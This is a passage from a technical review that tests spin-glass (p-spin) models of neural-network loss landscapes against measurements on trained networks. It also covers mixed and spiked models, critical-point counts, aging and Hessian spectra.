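They conclude that the number of critical points first rises with depth and then falls, and that very deep networks are easier to optimise because they have fewer critical points that can trap the optimiser. Their formula counts complex solutions, so apart from a factor of 2 it gives the upper limit stated earlier, not the average number of critical points. The average also rises and then falls, peaking at eight or nine layers.

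Most of these critical points are saddles, however, so the number of minima is a better measure of the traps. For the 2,001,000 weights of the earlier example, the complexity functions give these averages, to leading order:

| Layers H | Width Λ | All critical points | Minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1414 | 2828 | 2 |
| 3 | 1000 | e^347 | e^13 |
| 9 | 500 | e^520 | e^131 |
| 42 | 221 | e^410 | e^200 |
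| 100 | 142 | e^327 | e^187 |

The number of minima rises until about 42 layers, then falls so slowly that it would return to the three-layer level only at several hundred thousand layers. In Becker and colleagues' own model, a network with 100 layers has vastly more minima than one with three, and its typical minima lie further above the ground state, although they write that deep networks have fewer minima.

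Becker and colleagues also claim that minima lie closer together in deeper networks. Their evidence is an upper bound on the number of pairs of critical points at a given distance, relative to the number of critical points. The bound rises with depth, but a higher upper bound does not show that there are more such pairs. According to Subag's results, for every degree of 3 or more, nearly all pairs of deep minima in the pure model are almost perpendicular.

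Lower minima are narrower, because lower energy raises every curvature. Becker and colleagues also find that this trade-off weakens with depth. The semicircle law confirms this and shows that most of the weakening comes from deeper networks having fewer variables. Just below the threshold, lowering the energy density by a small amount raises the average logarithm of the curvatures by √(H/(H−1)) times that amount. This factor falls only from 1.22 at three layers to 1.01 at 100. The total over all directions also scales with the number of variables, Λ, which falls from 1000 to 142.

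They compared these claims with small networks trained on ten standard data sets and reported qualitative agreement on the distances and the trade-off. Both networks had 726 weights, one with two hidden layers and the other with six. (The paper gives 22 units per layer for both, but the deeper one has 726 weights only with 11.) They did not count critical points, which they considered too difficult, so the experiment doesn't test their claim about the number of traps.

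## What measurements on trained networks show

The pure model makes several testable predictions about trained networks. The share of downhill directions should rise with the loss along a known curve. Independent runs should end at nearly the same loss, slightly above the lowest possible loss. Training should slow down the longer it runs, and the eigenvalues of the Hessian should form a shifted semicircle.

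Researchers made most of the relevant measurements between 2014 and 2023, on networks far smaller than those in use today. The networks in a later study, *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (Kerr Winter and Janssen, 2025), still had at most 34,522 weights. None of these experiments involved a large language model.

### The index and the loss

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues tested the first prediction on small networks in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). They started from Bray and Dean's (2007) result for random Gaussian functions, which resembles the p-spin model's index curve.

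They used Newton's method to find critical points. At each step, it approximates the gradient by a linear function of the weights and moves to where that approximation is zero. It can find critical points of any index because it converges to saddles as well as minima, whereas gradient descent moves away from saddles.

On shrunken MNIST images, Dauphin and colleagues ran 200 searches for critical points. Half started near points that training had passed in its first 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and half started from random weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained 100 networks for between 10 and 300 epochs and then searched for a critical point near each. On both data sets, the critical points lay along a rising curve, with more negative eigenvalues at higher error.

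They compared only this trend with the theory, not the exact shape of the curve. The trend alone is weak evidence, since a simulated liquid and a linear autoencoder with one hidden unit also show it. The autoencoder is a network without nonlinearities that learns to reproduce its input. At each of its critical points except the one with all weights zero, it keeps one principal component of the data and discards the others. (Principal components are perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the data vary along them.) If the network keeps the k-th component, its loss is the total variance along the others, and it has exactly k − 1 downhill directions, one towards each component with a larger variance. The index therefore rises with the loss, although this network has no random couplings and no local minima with a higher loss than the global minimum.

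It is also doubtful that the searches found critical points. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that methods of this kind can stall elsewhere. A one-variable version of their example is

f(x) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x.

The function f(x) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x has only one critical point, at x = −3. Its slope also has a local minimum at x = √2, where the slope is 3.34 and the second derivative is zero. A search that reduces the slope step by step can therefore settle there. With many variables, this can happen wherever the gradient is nonzero but the Hessian multiplied by the gradient is zero. Frye and colleagues call such points gradient-flat and expect them to be common in networks, because network Hessians have many eigenvalues close to zero.

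A more robust variant of Newton's method was run 100 times on an autoencoder with two hidden layers, using 10,000 MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. After 500 steps, 14 searches had reached a squared gradient below 10^(−10), the criterion for a likely critical point, 28 had ended in gradient-flat regions, and 58 met neither criterion. In 99 of the 100 searches, at least half of the gradient lay in flat directions at one or more steps.

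Frye and colleagues plotted the index against the loss at the flattest point of each search and obtained the same rising curve as Dauphin and colleagues, although most of these points were not critical. The points that were likely critical did not follow the curve. They all had the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero, and their index was low but nonzero. Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small the gradient was at their points, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether those points were critical.

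Despite this objection, the rising curve may reflect a real link between loss and curvature in networks, because in the pure model energy and curvature are linked at typical points of the sphere, whether or not they are critical. But the curve cannot show that networks lack minima at high loss, because that claim concerns true critical points. Frye and colleagues did find a poor local minimum in another network, which had enough parameters to fit 50 randomly labelled images.

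Choromanska and colleagues computed the Hessian at the points where training ended, for networks with 10 to 100 hidden units. They set every eigenvalue smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero. The fraction of eigenvalues that were still negative was at most of order 0.01, so training had not stopped at a saddle with many downhill directions. But the test is too coarse to locate a threshold. In the model with p = 3, a point with 1 per cent of its directions downhill has an energy density of about −1.53, which is 0.1 above the threshold. This gap is more than four times the width of the band that contains the minima.

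### How closely the final losses agree

Choromanska and colleagues tested whether independent runs end at the same loss by running 1000 descents at each of several sizes of spin glass and network. The spin glasses had 25 to 500 variables. The networks had one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units and were trained for 200 epochs on MNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. The optimiser was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small batch of examples. As the number of variables grew, the spin-glass energies clustered more tightly around the threshold. The networks' losses also varied less as the hidden layer grew.

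Comparing systems of different sizes requires a common scale. In the spin-glass theory, that scale is the energy divided by the number of variables. No such rule exists for the networks, so Choromanska and colleagues fitted the mean loss with the formula e^(αn^β), where n is the number of hidden units, and divided each loss by the fitted value. This makes the averages roughly equal by construction, so only the spread around them is informative. The histograms also show test losses, measured on images the networks had not trained on, whereas the Hamiltonian represents the training loss.

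A shrinking spread can be explained without a spin glass. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum over its hidden units, each with its own random initial weights. With more units, their differences average out, and the whole course of training becomes more predictable. A landscape in which every minimum is global would also bring all long enough runs to the same loss. Under the mapping, these networks correspond to p = 2, and the p = 2 model has only two minima, both global. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a band of nearly equal minima from a landscape with no poor minima.

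Choromanska and colleagues also measured the correlation between training loss and test loss across the runs:

| Hidden units | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.41 |

"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" took the decline in correlation between training and test loss as a further sign that finding the lowest training loss is of little use for performance on new data. But the correlation also falls if the training losses become more alike. Suppose the test loss equals the training loss plus independent noise of a fixed size. A 2.6-fold reduction in the spread of the training losses then lowers the correlation from 0.76 to 0.41, even though reducing the training loss by one unit still reduces the test loss by one unit on average at every network size.

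### Is there a floor above the lowest loss?

The model also predicts that the common final level lies above the lowest possible loss, and that adding noise for a limited time does not lower it. In *Explorations on high dimensional landscapes* (2014), Sagun, Güney and colleagues looked for such a level in spin glasses and in student networks trained to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. If student and teacher have the same architecture, the lowest possible loss is zero, because the student could copy the teacher's weights. They reported that final values in both systems fell in a narrow band, which gradient descent and SGD reached in about the same number of steps.

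In a related comparison on a subset of MNIST, Choromanska and colleagues found that SGD did at least as well as simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts one that raises the loss. Both results agree with the model, but they would also be unsurprising in a landscape with no barriers for noise to overcome.

Training can also stall at an error well above the lowest the network can reach. Dauphin and colleagues trained a deep autoencoder with SGD until its mean squared error stalled at 1.0, then switched to their "saddle-free" variant of Newton's method. This method divides the gradient along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the absolute value of the curvature, which lengthens steps along nearly flat directions while still moving away from saddles. The error fell to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69. The method also improved a recurrent network with 120 hidden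 units, which predicted text one character at a time, after SGD had stalled.

The clearest evidence against a floor comes from over-parameterised networks, which have enough parameters to fit all their training data. In *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues trained four architectures, from a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units to an 18-layer residual network with about 20 million weights. They usually kept training long after the network had classified every training example correctly, and the training loss approached zero, its lowest possible value.

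For p = 3, such a result might be only weak evidence, since the model's threshold is just 1.4 per cent short of the greatest possible descent. The gap is larger for deeper networks. Kerr Winter and Janssen used six hidden layers, and so seven layers of weights, which corresponds to p = 7. Solving for the ground state level at p = 7 puts the threshold about 8 per cent short. Their loss is 0.5 when all weights are zero, so a proportional shortfall would leave a loss of about 0.04, but their over-parameterised networks reached about 10^(−10).

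Kerr Winter and Janssen found that whether a run reached a loss near zero depended strongly on its initial weights, even when the network was large enough to do so. This also conflicts with the model, in which runs from different random starts should end at almost the same level. However, the layers of these networks had at most 82 units, and the prediction holds only in the limit of large size.

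Smaller networks do level off above zero. Kerr Winter and Janssen put the transition at about 0.18 weights per training example, or roughly 11,000 weights for the 60,000 MNIST images. Below that ratio, the final loss was about 0.01. Baity-Jesi and colleagues also found that the loss leveled off above zero when they cut the hidden layer of their simplest network from 10,000 units to 10. But a network that cannot fit its data also has a positive lowest loss, so a positive final loss is not necessarily a floor in the model's sense.

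For very small networks, one can compare the final training loss directly with the losses at the minima. Herrera Segura, Montoya and Tapias (*Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks*, 2022) trained networks with about 70 parameters to predict which of four stable arrangements a group of three atoms would settle into. Earlier work had searched the same landscapes and found about 10 minima with one hidden layer, 1000 with two and 10,000 with three. The lowest minimum had a loss of about 0.5 in each case. Training reached this level with all three architectures, so it got close to the lowest minimum found even in landscapes with thousands of them.

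### Aging with and without spare parameters

In the pure model at low temperature, the time needed to move a given distance grows in proportion to the system's age. Baity-Jesi and colleagues looked for this slowdown in neural networks by measuring the mean squared displacement, which is the average squared change in a weight between age t_w and age t_w + t. For comparison, they solved the 3-spin model's dynamical equations at about four-fifths of the temperature below which the slowdown appears.

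The networks went through three stages. At first the loss hardly changed. It then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and during this stage the networks aged. Once the loss was close to zero, the aging stopped. The gradient noise of SGD had weakened by then, but when Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided the displacements by the noise strength, the curves for different ages nearly coincided. They concluded that the weights were diffusing along the bottom of the landscape.

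The 3-spin model ages as long as its energy is still approaching the limit. Its displacement curves also have a plateau, which corresponds to the one in the correlation, but the networks' curves had none.

With its hidden layer cut to 10 units, the network had about 31,000 weights for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Its displacement curves now coincided at short times and separated later according to age, much as in the 3-spin model. Baity-Jesi and colleagues conjectured that a phase transition separates a glassy regime, in which networks have too few parameters to fit the data, from an easy regime in which they have more than enough.

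Herrera Segura and colleagues measured the aging of small networks more precisely. They recorded how long the weights took to move a fixed distance, starting from different ages. This time grew as a power of the age. On MNIST, with three hidden layers of 7 to 17 units, the exponent was 0.709 ± 0.017, whereas the pure model's solution gives 1. A tenfold increase in age therefore made these networks about five times slower, rather than ten. Part of the difference may come from SGD, because its noise changes during training, while the noise in the model has a fixed strength.

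Aging is a poor guide to the number of minima in a network's loss surface. Networks with 10, 1000 and 10,000 known minima all aged with about the same exponent. A chain with one unit in each of its three hidden layers aged similarly, although a day-long search of its landscape found only one pair of minima.

It does not even require a minimum. Take a single weight w with the loss e^(−w), and let gradient flow start from w = 0 at time 1. The weight then grows as log t, so between ages t_w and t_w + t it moves a distance of

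log(1 + t/t_w).

Only the ratio of the two times matters, as in the p-spin model, even though this landscape is a smooth exponential slope without randomness. Cross-entropy loss has the same exponential tail for examples that a network already classifies correctly by a wide margin, so the tail could cause some of the slowing in networks trained with this loss. It cannot explain all the slowing seen in trained networks, because the simplest network studied by Baity-Jesi and colleagues used squared error and also aged.

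Kerr Winter and Janssen replaced the noise of SGD with thermal noise, as in the model's Langevin dynamics. They reduced each MNIST image to ten numbers and trained the networks to separate even digits from odd ones. After initial training with SGD, they switched to Langevin dynamics at a range of temperatures and measured how quickly the weights moved away from their values at a given age.

At low temperature, networks aged if they had too few parameters or a penalty on large weights. Over-parameterised networks did not age at any temperature tested. Their weights diffused freely, over a time inversely proportional to the temperature. None of the networks showed the plateau that temporary trapping produces, and no relaxation time diverged at a positive temperature. The ages covered less than a factor of ten, too narrow a range to measure an aging exponent.

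The over-parameterised networks almost stopped moving once the noise was switched off, with a mean squared displacement of about 10^(−16) after 100,000 steps. But in the pure model with infinite N, gradient flow never settles.

Kerr Winter and Janssen did find some similarities to glasses. At low temperature the weights split into a slow group and a fast group, as particles do in a glass. The share of weights that stayed close to their earlier values fell roughly as t^(−0.48), which they compare with the exponent of −0.5 from a theory of structural glasses. But their formula for freely diffusing weights also decays as t^(−1/2) at long times, so this exponent is not specific to glasses.

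### The eigenvalues of the Hessian

At the threshold of the pure model, the curvatures follow a semicircle that starts at zero and has very little weight there. Dauphin and colleagues found that the distribution in trained networks was not a semicircle and had a large peak at zero. It did shift towards negative values as the error rose, as in the model.

Herrera Segura and colleagues found that the eigenvalues were widely spread at the start of training, but by the end most were near zero, with a few outliers, mainly positive. Some negative eigenvalues remained. In the pure model, an eigenvalue outside the semicircle is exponentially rare at a typical point, but these networks regularly had outliers.

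Over-parameterisation explains the peak at zero. If a network with one output fits its training data almost exactly under squared error, each example contributes curvature along only one direction in weight space, the one in which the output for that example changes fastest. With m examples, at most m directions are curved, and the rest are flat.

Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues, in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*, describe the random version of such a matrix, a sum of m terms built from independent Gaussian vectors with N entries each. If q = N/m is greater than 1, a fraction 1 − 1/q of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. The others follow the Marchenko–Pastur law and lie between (1 − √q)² and (1 + √q)². With three times as many weights as examples (q = 3), two-thirds of the eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between 0.54 and 7.46. The p-spin Hessian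 has no such limit on its number of curved directions, because each of its entries has its own random couplings.

This count cannot explain the peak in the smallest networks of Herrera Segura and colleagues, which had about 70 parameters and were trained on 1000 examples. Similar examples or redundant weights could cause the peak, since both leave directions in weight space along which the outputs hardly change.

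In Baskerville's thesis, the spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues of real networks' Hessians follow random-matrix statistics. This agreement supports using random-matrix theory for networks, but it isn't evidence for the p-spin model in particular, because many kinds of random matrix share these local statistics even when their overall eigenvalue densities differ.

The curvature can also depend on the loss in the opposite way from the p-spin model. In *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 900 parameters to classify 300 random points, randomly labeled with three classes. Once the network fitted them perfectly, they added thermal noise at a temperature T and watched the loss fluctuate.

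Each curved direction around a quadratic minimum adds T/2 to the average loss, however strong its curvature. Jules and colleagues inferred from the size of the fluctuations that only about 20 to 60 directions were curved, or 2 to 7 per cent of the total. In the pure model at low temperature, nearly every direction contributes. The effective number of examples contributing to the loss was also small, about half the number of curved directions, or 10 to 30 out of 300. These examples were close to the boundary between classes.

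However, the eigenvalues of the Hessian grew in proportion to the temperature T, and the correlation time of the loss shrank as 1/T. Neither would depend on temperature around a quadratic minimum, so the minimum was not really quadratic. Jules and colleagues attribute the temperature dependence to the exponential tail of the cross-entropy loss. The second derivative of e^(−w) is e^(−w), so the curvature is proportional to the loss, and both rise with temperature.

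Near the bottom, the loss surface of such a network becomes flatter as the loss falls, whereas in the pure model the deepest minima are the narrowest.

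## What changes when terms of different degree are mixed

Trained networks don't match several of the pure model's predictions, and some of these mismatches could arise because all the model's terms have the same degree. Residual networks, for example, map to a sum of terms of many degrees. A mixed model removes only this restriction and keeps the sphere, the Gaussian couplings and the mean-field structure, so comparing the two models shows which predictions depend on having a single degree.

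The Hamiltonian of a mixed model is a sum of independent pure terms, and its covariance is N f(q), where f(q) = Σ a_p q^p with nonnegative weights a_p. In the examples below, the weights sum to 1, so f(1) = 1 and energies have the same scale as in the pure model. A "(3+4) model" mixes degrees 3 and 4, with equal weights unless stated otherwise, so f(q) = (q³ + q⁴)/2. From here on, f′ and f″ without an argument are the derivatives at q = 1. The average degree is f′, which is 3.5 for the equal-weight (3+4) model.

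### Minima and saddles at the same energy

The curvatures of a critical point still form a semicircle, now with radius 2√f″ and centre

μ = −(σ·∇H)/N.

In the pure model, Euler's identity fixes this shift, μ, at −pu. In a mixture, points with the same energy can have different values of μ. A critical point is typically a stable minimum if μ exceeds μ_mg = 2√f″, a marginal minimum if μ equals μ_mg, and a saddle if μ is smaller.

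The count of critical points therefore needs two variables. Pacco gives the growth rate of the average number with energy density u and shift μ. When f(1) = 1, his formula simplifies to

Σ(u, μ) = D(μ) − u²/2 − (μ + f′u)²/(2V), with V = f″ + f′ − f′².

The term u²/2 is the cost of an unusual energy, as in the pure model. The last term is the cost of a shift that differs from −f′u, the average shift of points at energy density u. V is the variance of the degree, if one picks each degree with a probability equal to its weight. The remaining factors of the Kac–Rice formula go into

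D(μ) = μ²/(4f″) + ½ log(f″/f′) for μ between −μ_mg and μ_mg,

D(μ) = μ/(μ + r) + log((μ + r)/2) − ½ log f′ for μ above μ_mg, with r = √(μ² − 4f″).

In the pure model V is zero, so the last term of Σ allows only the shift μ = −pu. Substituting this into the other terms recovers the pure model's parabola.

For the (3+4) model, V = 1/4 and μ_mg = 6. Setting μ = 6 in the formula shows that marginal minima are exponentially numerous at every energy density from about −1.716 to −1.644. At u = −1.69, the formula allows shifts μ from about 5.88 to 6.11. This energy therefore has stable minima whose smallest curvature is as large as 0.11, marginal minima, and saddles with up to 0.2 per cent of their directions leading down. Even this small fraction makes the index at one energy vary by an amount proportional to N, unlike in the pure model.

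### The threshold in a mixture

Because marginal minima now cover a range of energies, marginality alone no longer defines a threshold. At each energy, however, one shift is more common than all others. The threshold energy E_th is the energy density at which this most common shift equals μ_mg. Maximising Σ over μ gives

E_th = −[(f′ − 1)/√f″ + √f″/f′].

In the pure model, f′ = p and f″ = p(p−1), so both terms in the bracket equal √((p−1)/p) and the threshold is the usual −2√((p−1)/p). For the (3+4) model, the threshold is −71/42, or about −1.690.

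In the (3+4) model, marginal minima are most numerous at an energy of −1.68, not at the threshold. Saddles exponentially outnumber them at that energy, and Folena and colleagues suggest that this is why descent from a random start does not reach these minima.

Pacco also reports a calculation for pairs of critical points, in which marginal minima are arbitrarily close to one another only at the threshold energy. Above and below that energy, they are isolated, with barriers proportional to N between them.

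### A better start ends lower

One can prepare a better starting point than a random one by running Langevin dynamics at a temperature T until the configuration follows the Gibbs distribution, then switching off the noise. Reaching this distribution takes a time independent of N as long as T is above the freezing temperature, at which aging sets in. In the pure model, this preparation does not lower the final energy, because descent still ends at the threshold.

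Folena and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape* by solving the dynamical equations of the (3+4) model for infinite N, up to a time of about 2500. The freezing temperature of this model is 0.805. They found three kinds of behaviour:

| Temperature of the start | Final energy | End state | Memory of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
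| Above about 0.91 | Threshold, −1.690 | Marginal | None |
| 0.798 to about 0.91 | Below the threshold, lower for colder starts | Marginal | Some |
| Below 0.798 | −1.700 or lower | Stable minimum | Some |

In runs started just above the freezing temperature, the energy fell below −1.690 within the simulated time. Gradient flow cannot raise the energy, so the main finding does not rest on extrapolation. The numerical error in the energy was about one part in ten million, far smaller than the effect. Adding a little thermal noise during the descent did not change the result.

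Memory of the starting configuration is harder to establish. The overlap between the starting and current configurations falls so slowly that Folena and colleagues did not at first extrapolate it to infinite time, although their curves suggest a positive limit for cold starts. The onset temperature of 0.91 comes from an approximate solution, and they leave open whether it marks a true phase transition or a gradual change.

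The better start, at 0.798, ends only about 0.009 below the threshold, but that is at least a fifth of the distance from the threshold to the ground state. This distance is at most 0.043, because the average number of critical points becomes exponentially small below an energy of about −1.733.

### Simulations at finite size

Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2020), in *Gradient descent dynamics in the mixed p-spin spherical model*, looked for the same effect in direct simulations. They used the (2+3) model, which has about N³ couplings instead of N⁴. To reach large sizes, they kept only a small random fraction of the couplings and made these stronger to compensate. They also avoided the slow preparation of cold starts by planting, which means they chose the starting configuration first and then drew couplings that made it a typical equilibrium configuration.

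The average energy closely followed the infinite-N equations up to time 900 for N = 8192 and N = 32,768, from both random and cold starts. The runs from cold starts went below this mixture's threshold energy of −1.55.

Planting gives only one start for each draw of the couplings. To compare many starts in a single landscape, smaller systems, with N = 2000 and N = 4000, were cooled slowly to different temperatures before descending to a minimum. In the (2+3) model with N = 4000, starts from temperatures below about 1.35 reached lower energies on average than random starts. For infinite N, this effect is expected to begin at 1.25. In the pure 3-spin model, the average final energy was the same for every starting temperature above freezing.

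The overlap with the starting configuration separated the two models less clearly. At N = 4000, both kept a noticeable overlap with cold starts. At N = 32,768, the overlap was smaller in the pure model but almost unchanged in the mixture, as expected if only the mixture keeps a memory of its start in the limit.

### Proposals for what sets the final energy

No exact formula exists for the final energy from a cold start in the range where descent ages and keeps a memory of its start. Folena and colleagues tried several explanations for the (3+4) model. One extends the Cugliandolo–Kurchan solution by assuming that the system ages inside a limited region around its start. This solution exists only for starting temperatures between 0.798 and 0.803, which are below the freezing temperature, but ageing with memory already appears for starts above the freezing temperature. The solution also predicts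 a ratio of response to correlation of about 0.3, whereas the numerical solution gives 0.52.

They also counted the critical points at a fixed overlap with the starting configuration. The energy at which marginal minima become dominant falls as this overlap grows, which is the right trend. But the count does not determine the overlap, and when they took it from the observed final energy, other quantities were wrong. Their most accurate description combines the measured response ratio with an assumed linear relation between two overlaps. It reproduces the final energies well and gives the onset at 0.91, but it is partly a fit to the numerical solution.

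A different proposal concerns random starts. Kent-Dobias (2024), in *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems*, studies the set of all configurations with a given energy. He computes its average Euler characteristic, a number that is large and positive for a set made of many separate sphere-like pieces, and large and negative for a set with many holes. As the energy falls, the average changes from negative to positive at the shattering energy, which for f(1) = 1 is

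E_sh = −2√(1 − 1/f′).

The simplest interpretation is that the set breaks into many disconnected pieces at this energy. Kent-Dobias conjectures that descent from a random start ends there.

The shattering energy equals the threshold in the pure model but is always higher in a mixture. This is because the two terms in the bracket of E_th multiply to 1 − 1/f′, and the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, with equality only when the numbers are equal. For the (3+4) model the difference is less than 0.0002, so it would be hard to detect numerically.

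Kent-Dobias compared the conjecture with final energies that an earlier study extrapolated for mixtures of more widely separated degrees. These energies lay above the threshold and near the shattering energy, but they differed from the shattering energy by about as much as two extrapolation methods differed from each other. He calls the evidence "compelling but inconclusive". The conjecture also lacks a mechanism, because a trajectory confined to one piece can still descend within that piece.

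### A solution for random starts

In August 2026, Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Phase Diagram and Exact Asymptotic Energies of Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses*, derived the final energy of gradient flow from random starts. They treat mixtures of two degrees,

f(q) = λq^p + (1−λ)q^s, with s > p.

Their solution is based on effective temperatures. In thermal equilibrium at temperature T, the response R equals 1/T times the rate at which the correlation C(t,t′) changes with t′. An aging system does not obey this rule, but one can still define a factor X by

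R(t,t′) = X(C) ∂C(t,t′)/∂t′.

The quantity 1/X acts as a temperature for motion on the timescale over which the correlation falls to C. The pure model with p ≥ 3 has one such temperature for all its slow motion, but a mixture can have several or a continuous range.

The derivation makes three assumptions. Within each timescale, the motion has a single effective temperature. Between widely separated timescales, correlations are ultrametric: for three times in order, the correlation between the first and last equals the smaller of the two correlations with the middle one. Finally, if several stable solutions exist, gradient flow ends in the one with the highest energy, because it meets that one first on its way down. Lang and colleagues do not prove these assumptions, but they obtain definite predictions from them. The final energy density is

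E_asym = −f′/√f″ − ∫₀¹ f′(c) X(c) dc.

The first term comes from fast motion and the integral from slow aging. If there is only one effective temperature, X is the constant √f″/f′ − 1/√f″. Since the integral of f′(c) is 1, the formula then reduces to the threshold energy E_th.

Many earlier treatments assume that the system forgets its past. Lang and colleagues do not assume this, but find that it holds in every phase they describe. It may not hold for all mean-field spin glasses. Bernaschi, Billoire and colleagues (2019) simulated two models with spins of ±1 from random starts and found signs of lasting memory (*Strong ergodicity breaking in aging of mean field spin glasses*).

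### The algorithmic bound

Lang and colleagues compare the final energy with the algorithmic bound,

E_alg = −∫₀¹ √f″(q) dq.

This is the lowest energy density that the stable algorithms described earlier can reach. For the pure model, the integral equals the threshold energy. Lang and colleagues cite a proof of the bound for mixtures of even degrees and a conjecture that it holds for other mixtures, including most of the examples here.

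For the (3+4) model, E_alg is −1.6995. Descent from a start at temperature 0.798 ends slightly lower, at −1.6998. This is consistent with the bound because 0.798 is below the freezing temperature, and ordinary dynamics would need a time exponential in N to prepare such a start.

The bound also shows that the threshold formula cannot hold for all mixtures. In the (2+9) model with λ = 0.9, the formula gives −1.678, which gradient flow cannot reach in a fixed time because E_alg is −1.591. The new solution replaces the single effective temperature with a richer set of temperatures and gives −1.590, less than 0.001 above the bound.

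### Phases of the mixed models

The (2+9) model has three phases, depending on the weight λ of the quadratic term:

| λ | Effective temperatures | Final energy from a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3/7 | One | E_th |
| 3/7 to 0.964 | One, plus a continuous range | Above both E_alg and the threshold formula |
| Above 0.964 | A continuous range | E_alg |

The same sequence occurs in every (2+s) model with s > 3, with boundaries at λ = s/(3(s−2)) and λ = s²(s−1)/((s−2)(s²+s+6)). In the last phase, X(c) equals f‴(c)/(2f″(c)^(3/2)). Integrating the energy formula by parts then gives −∫√f″, so gradient flow reaches the algorithmic bound.

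Subag proved that the ground state level is also −∫√f″ whenever 1/√f″(q) is concave in q, which holds throughout this phase. Descent from a random start therefore approaches the lowest possible energy density, as it does for p = 2.

If all degrees are at least 3, descent never reaches the bound. For (3+s) models with s below 10, there is one effective temperature at every λ, and descent ends at the threshold. In the (3+9) model with equal weights, the threshold energy is −1.841, while E_alg is −1.934. Other algorithms could reach lower energies than descent, such as those that build up the configuration step by step from the centre of the sphere.

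For s above 10, more phases appear. As λ increases, the (3+15) model changes from one effective temperature to two at λ = 0.752. It gains a continuous range between them at 0.865, loses one of the two at 0.967, and returns to a single effective temperature at 0.996. The final energy stays strictly above E_alg throughout.

Lang and colleagues checked the predicted X(C) against numerical solutions of the full equations for the (3+15) model at λ = 0.8 and the (2+9) model at λ = 0.9. In both cases the curves moved steadily towards the prediction, but slowly, and they had not reached it, especially at small correlations, so the check supports the assumptions but does not confirm them.

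The new solution is inconsistent with the shattering conjecture. For the equal (3+9) mixture, it predicts a final energy of −1.841, while the shattering energy is −1.826. This gap of 0.015 is large enough that longer numerical solutions of the model could distinguish the two predictions. The new solution places the final energy above the value given by the threshold formula in some mixtures, as earlier extrapolations had suggested, but not in all.

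### Which predictions need a single degree

Mixing mostly preserves the index curve. The two-variable complexity implies that the most common shift at energy density u is proportional to u and reaches μ_mg at E_th. The share of downhill directions at the most numerous critical points therefore depends on u/E_th as it does in the pure model. Mixing adds scatter around this curve, and the scatter grows with the variance V of the degrees. A network whose critical points lie on the curve would therefore be consistent with both the pure model and many mixtures.

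For large N, runs of a mixed model from different random starts should also still have nearly the same energy at a fixed time. Mixing therefore does not explain why Kerr Winter and Janssen's small networks ended at very different losses from different initial weights.

The universal stopping level does depend on purity. In the pure model, descent from a random start, descent from a slowly cooled start and the best stable algorithm all reach the same energy, whereas in the (3+4) model they reach three different energies within 0.01 of one another. The prediction that a better start brings no benefit therefore fails there, because cooling slowly before the final descent lowers the final energy, even if the cooling time does not grow with N.

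Mixed models weaken any test of the spin-glass picture that compares training methods. If careful initialisation or slow cooling lowers a network's final loss, that is evidence against the pure model but not against mixtures. If the methods give equal losses, as SGD and simulated annealing roughly did for Choromanska and colleagues, that is not evidence for the pure model over mixtures, because the whole gain from such methods in the (3+4) model is about half a per cent of the total descent.

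## Losses with a hidden signal, exact solutions or symmetries

Pure and mixed models consist entirely of noise. Real training data usually contain a pattern, a large enough network can fit them exactly, and the hidden units within a layer are interchangeable. Physicists have built solvable models with each of these features, and each feature changes what the threshold means.

### A signal hidden in the noise

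The labels dropped out of the 2015 mapping, so nothing in its Hamiltonian represents a pattern to learn. A simple way to restore one is to choose a configuration v on the sphere, called the signal, and lower the energy near it:

H(σ) − N r q^k/k, with q = (σ·v)/N.

Here H is the pure p-spin Hamiltonian, q is the overlap with the signal and r is the signal's strength. With k = p this is the spiked tensor model, in which a statistician tries to recover v from an array of noisy numbers. Ros, Ben Arous and colleagues (2018), in *Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models*, worked out how the minima change as r grows. (The values of r below are √2 times theirs, to match the convention used here.)

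Almost every point on the sphere is nearly perpendicular to v, so the noise creates most of its minima around q = 0, a region that Ros and colleagues call the equator. What happens to these minima depends on the slope and curvature of the signal term there.

With k = 1 the slope is nonzero, so every minimum shifts towards the signal. For p = 3, only one minimum remains once r exceeds 1.73.

When k ≥ 3, the signal term has zero slope and curvature at the equator, so critical points there keep their position, energy and Hessian however large r is. For p = k = 3, an isolated minimum first appears at r = 3.46, with overlap 0.71 and an energy density equal to the threshold. It becomes the global minimum at r = 3.62, where its overlap is 0.80. The landscape around it is smooth, but a rugged band of minima remains around the equator at every finite r, and the threshold minima of the original model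 are still the most numerous.

A random start has an overlap q of about 1/√N with the signal. For k = 3 the signal's pull is proportional to q², so it is initially only of order 1/N, and for large N descent should stop at the threshold as if there were no signal. The global minimum can lie far below the threshold. At r = 6 its energy density is about −2.26, compared with −1.63 at the threshold. The narrow gap between the threshold and the ground state at p = 3 is therefore specific to losses that are pure noise.

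### When threshold minima become saddles

With k = 2, the signal term's slope still vanishes at the equator, but its curvature does not. The signal therefore leaves critical points there in place and lowers the curvature in its own direction by r. The Hessian is the usual random matrix, whose spectrum is a shifted semicircle, plus a rank-one term from the signal.

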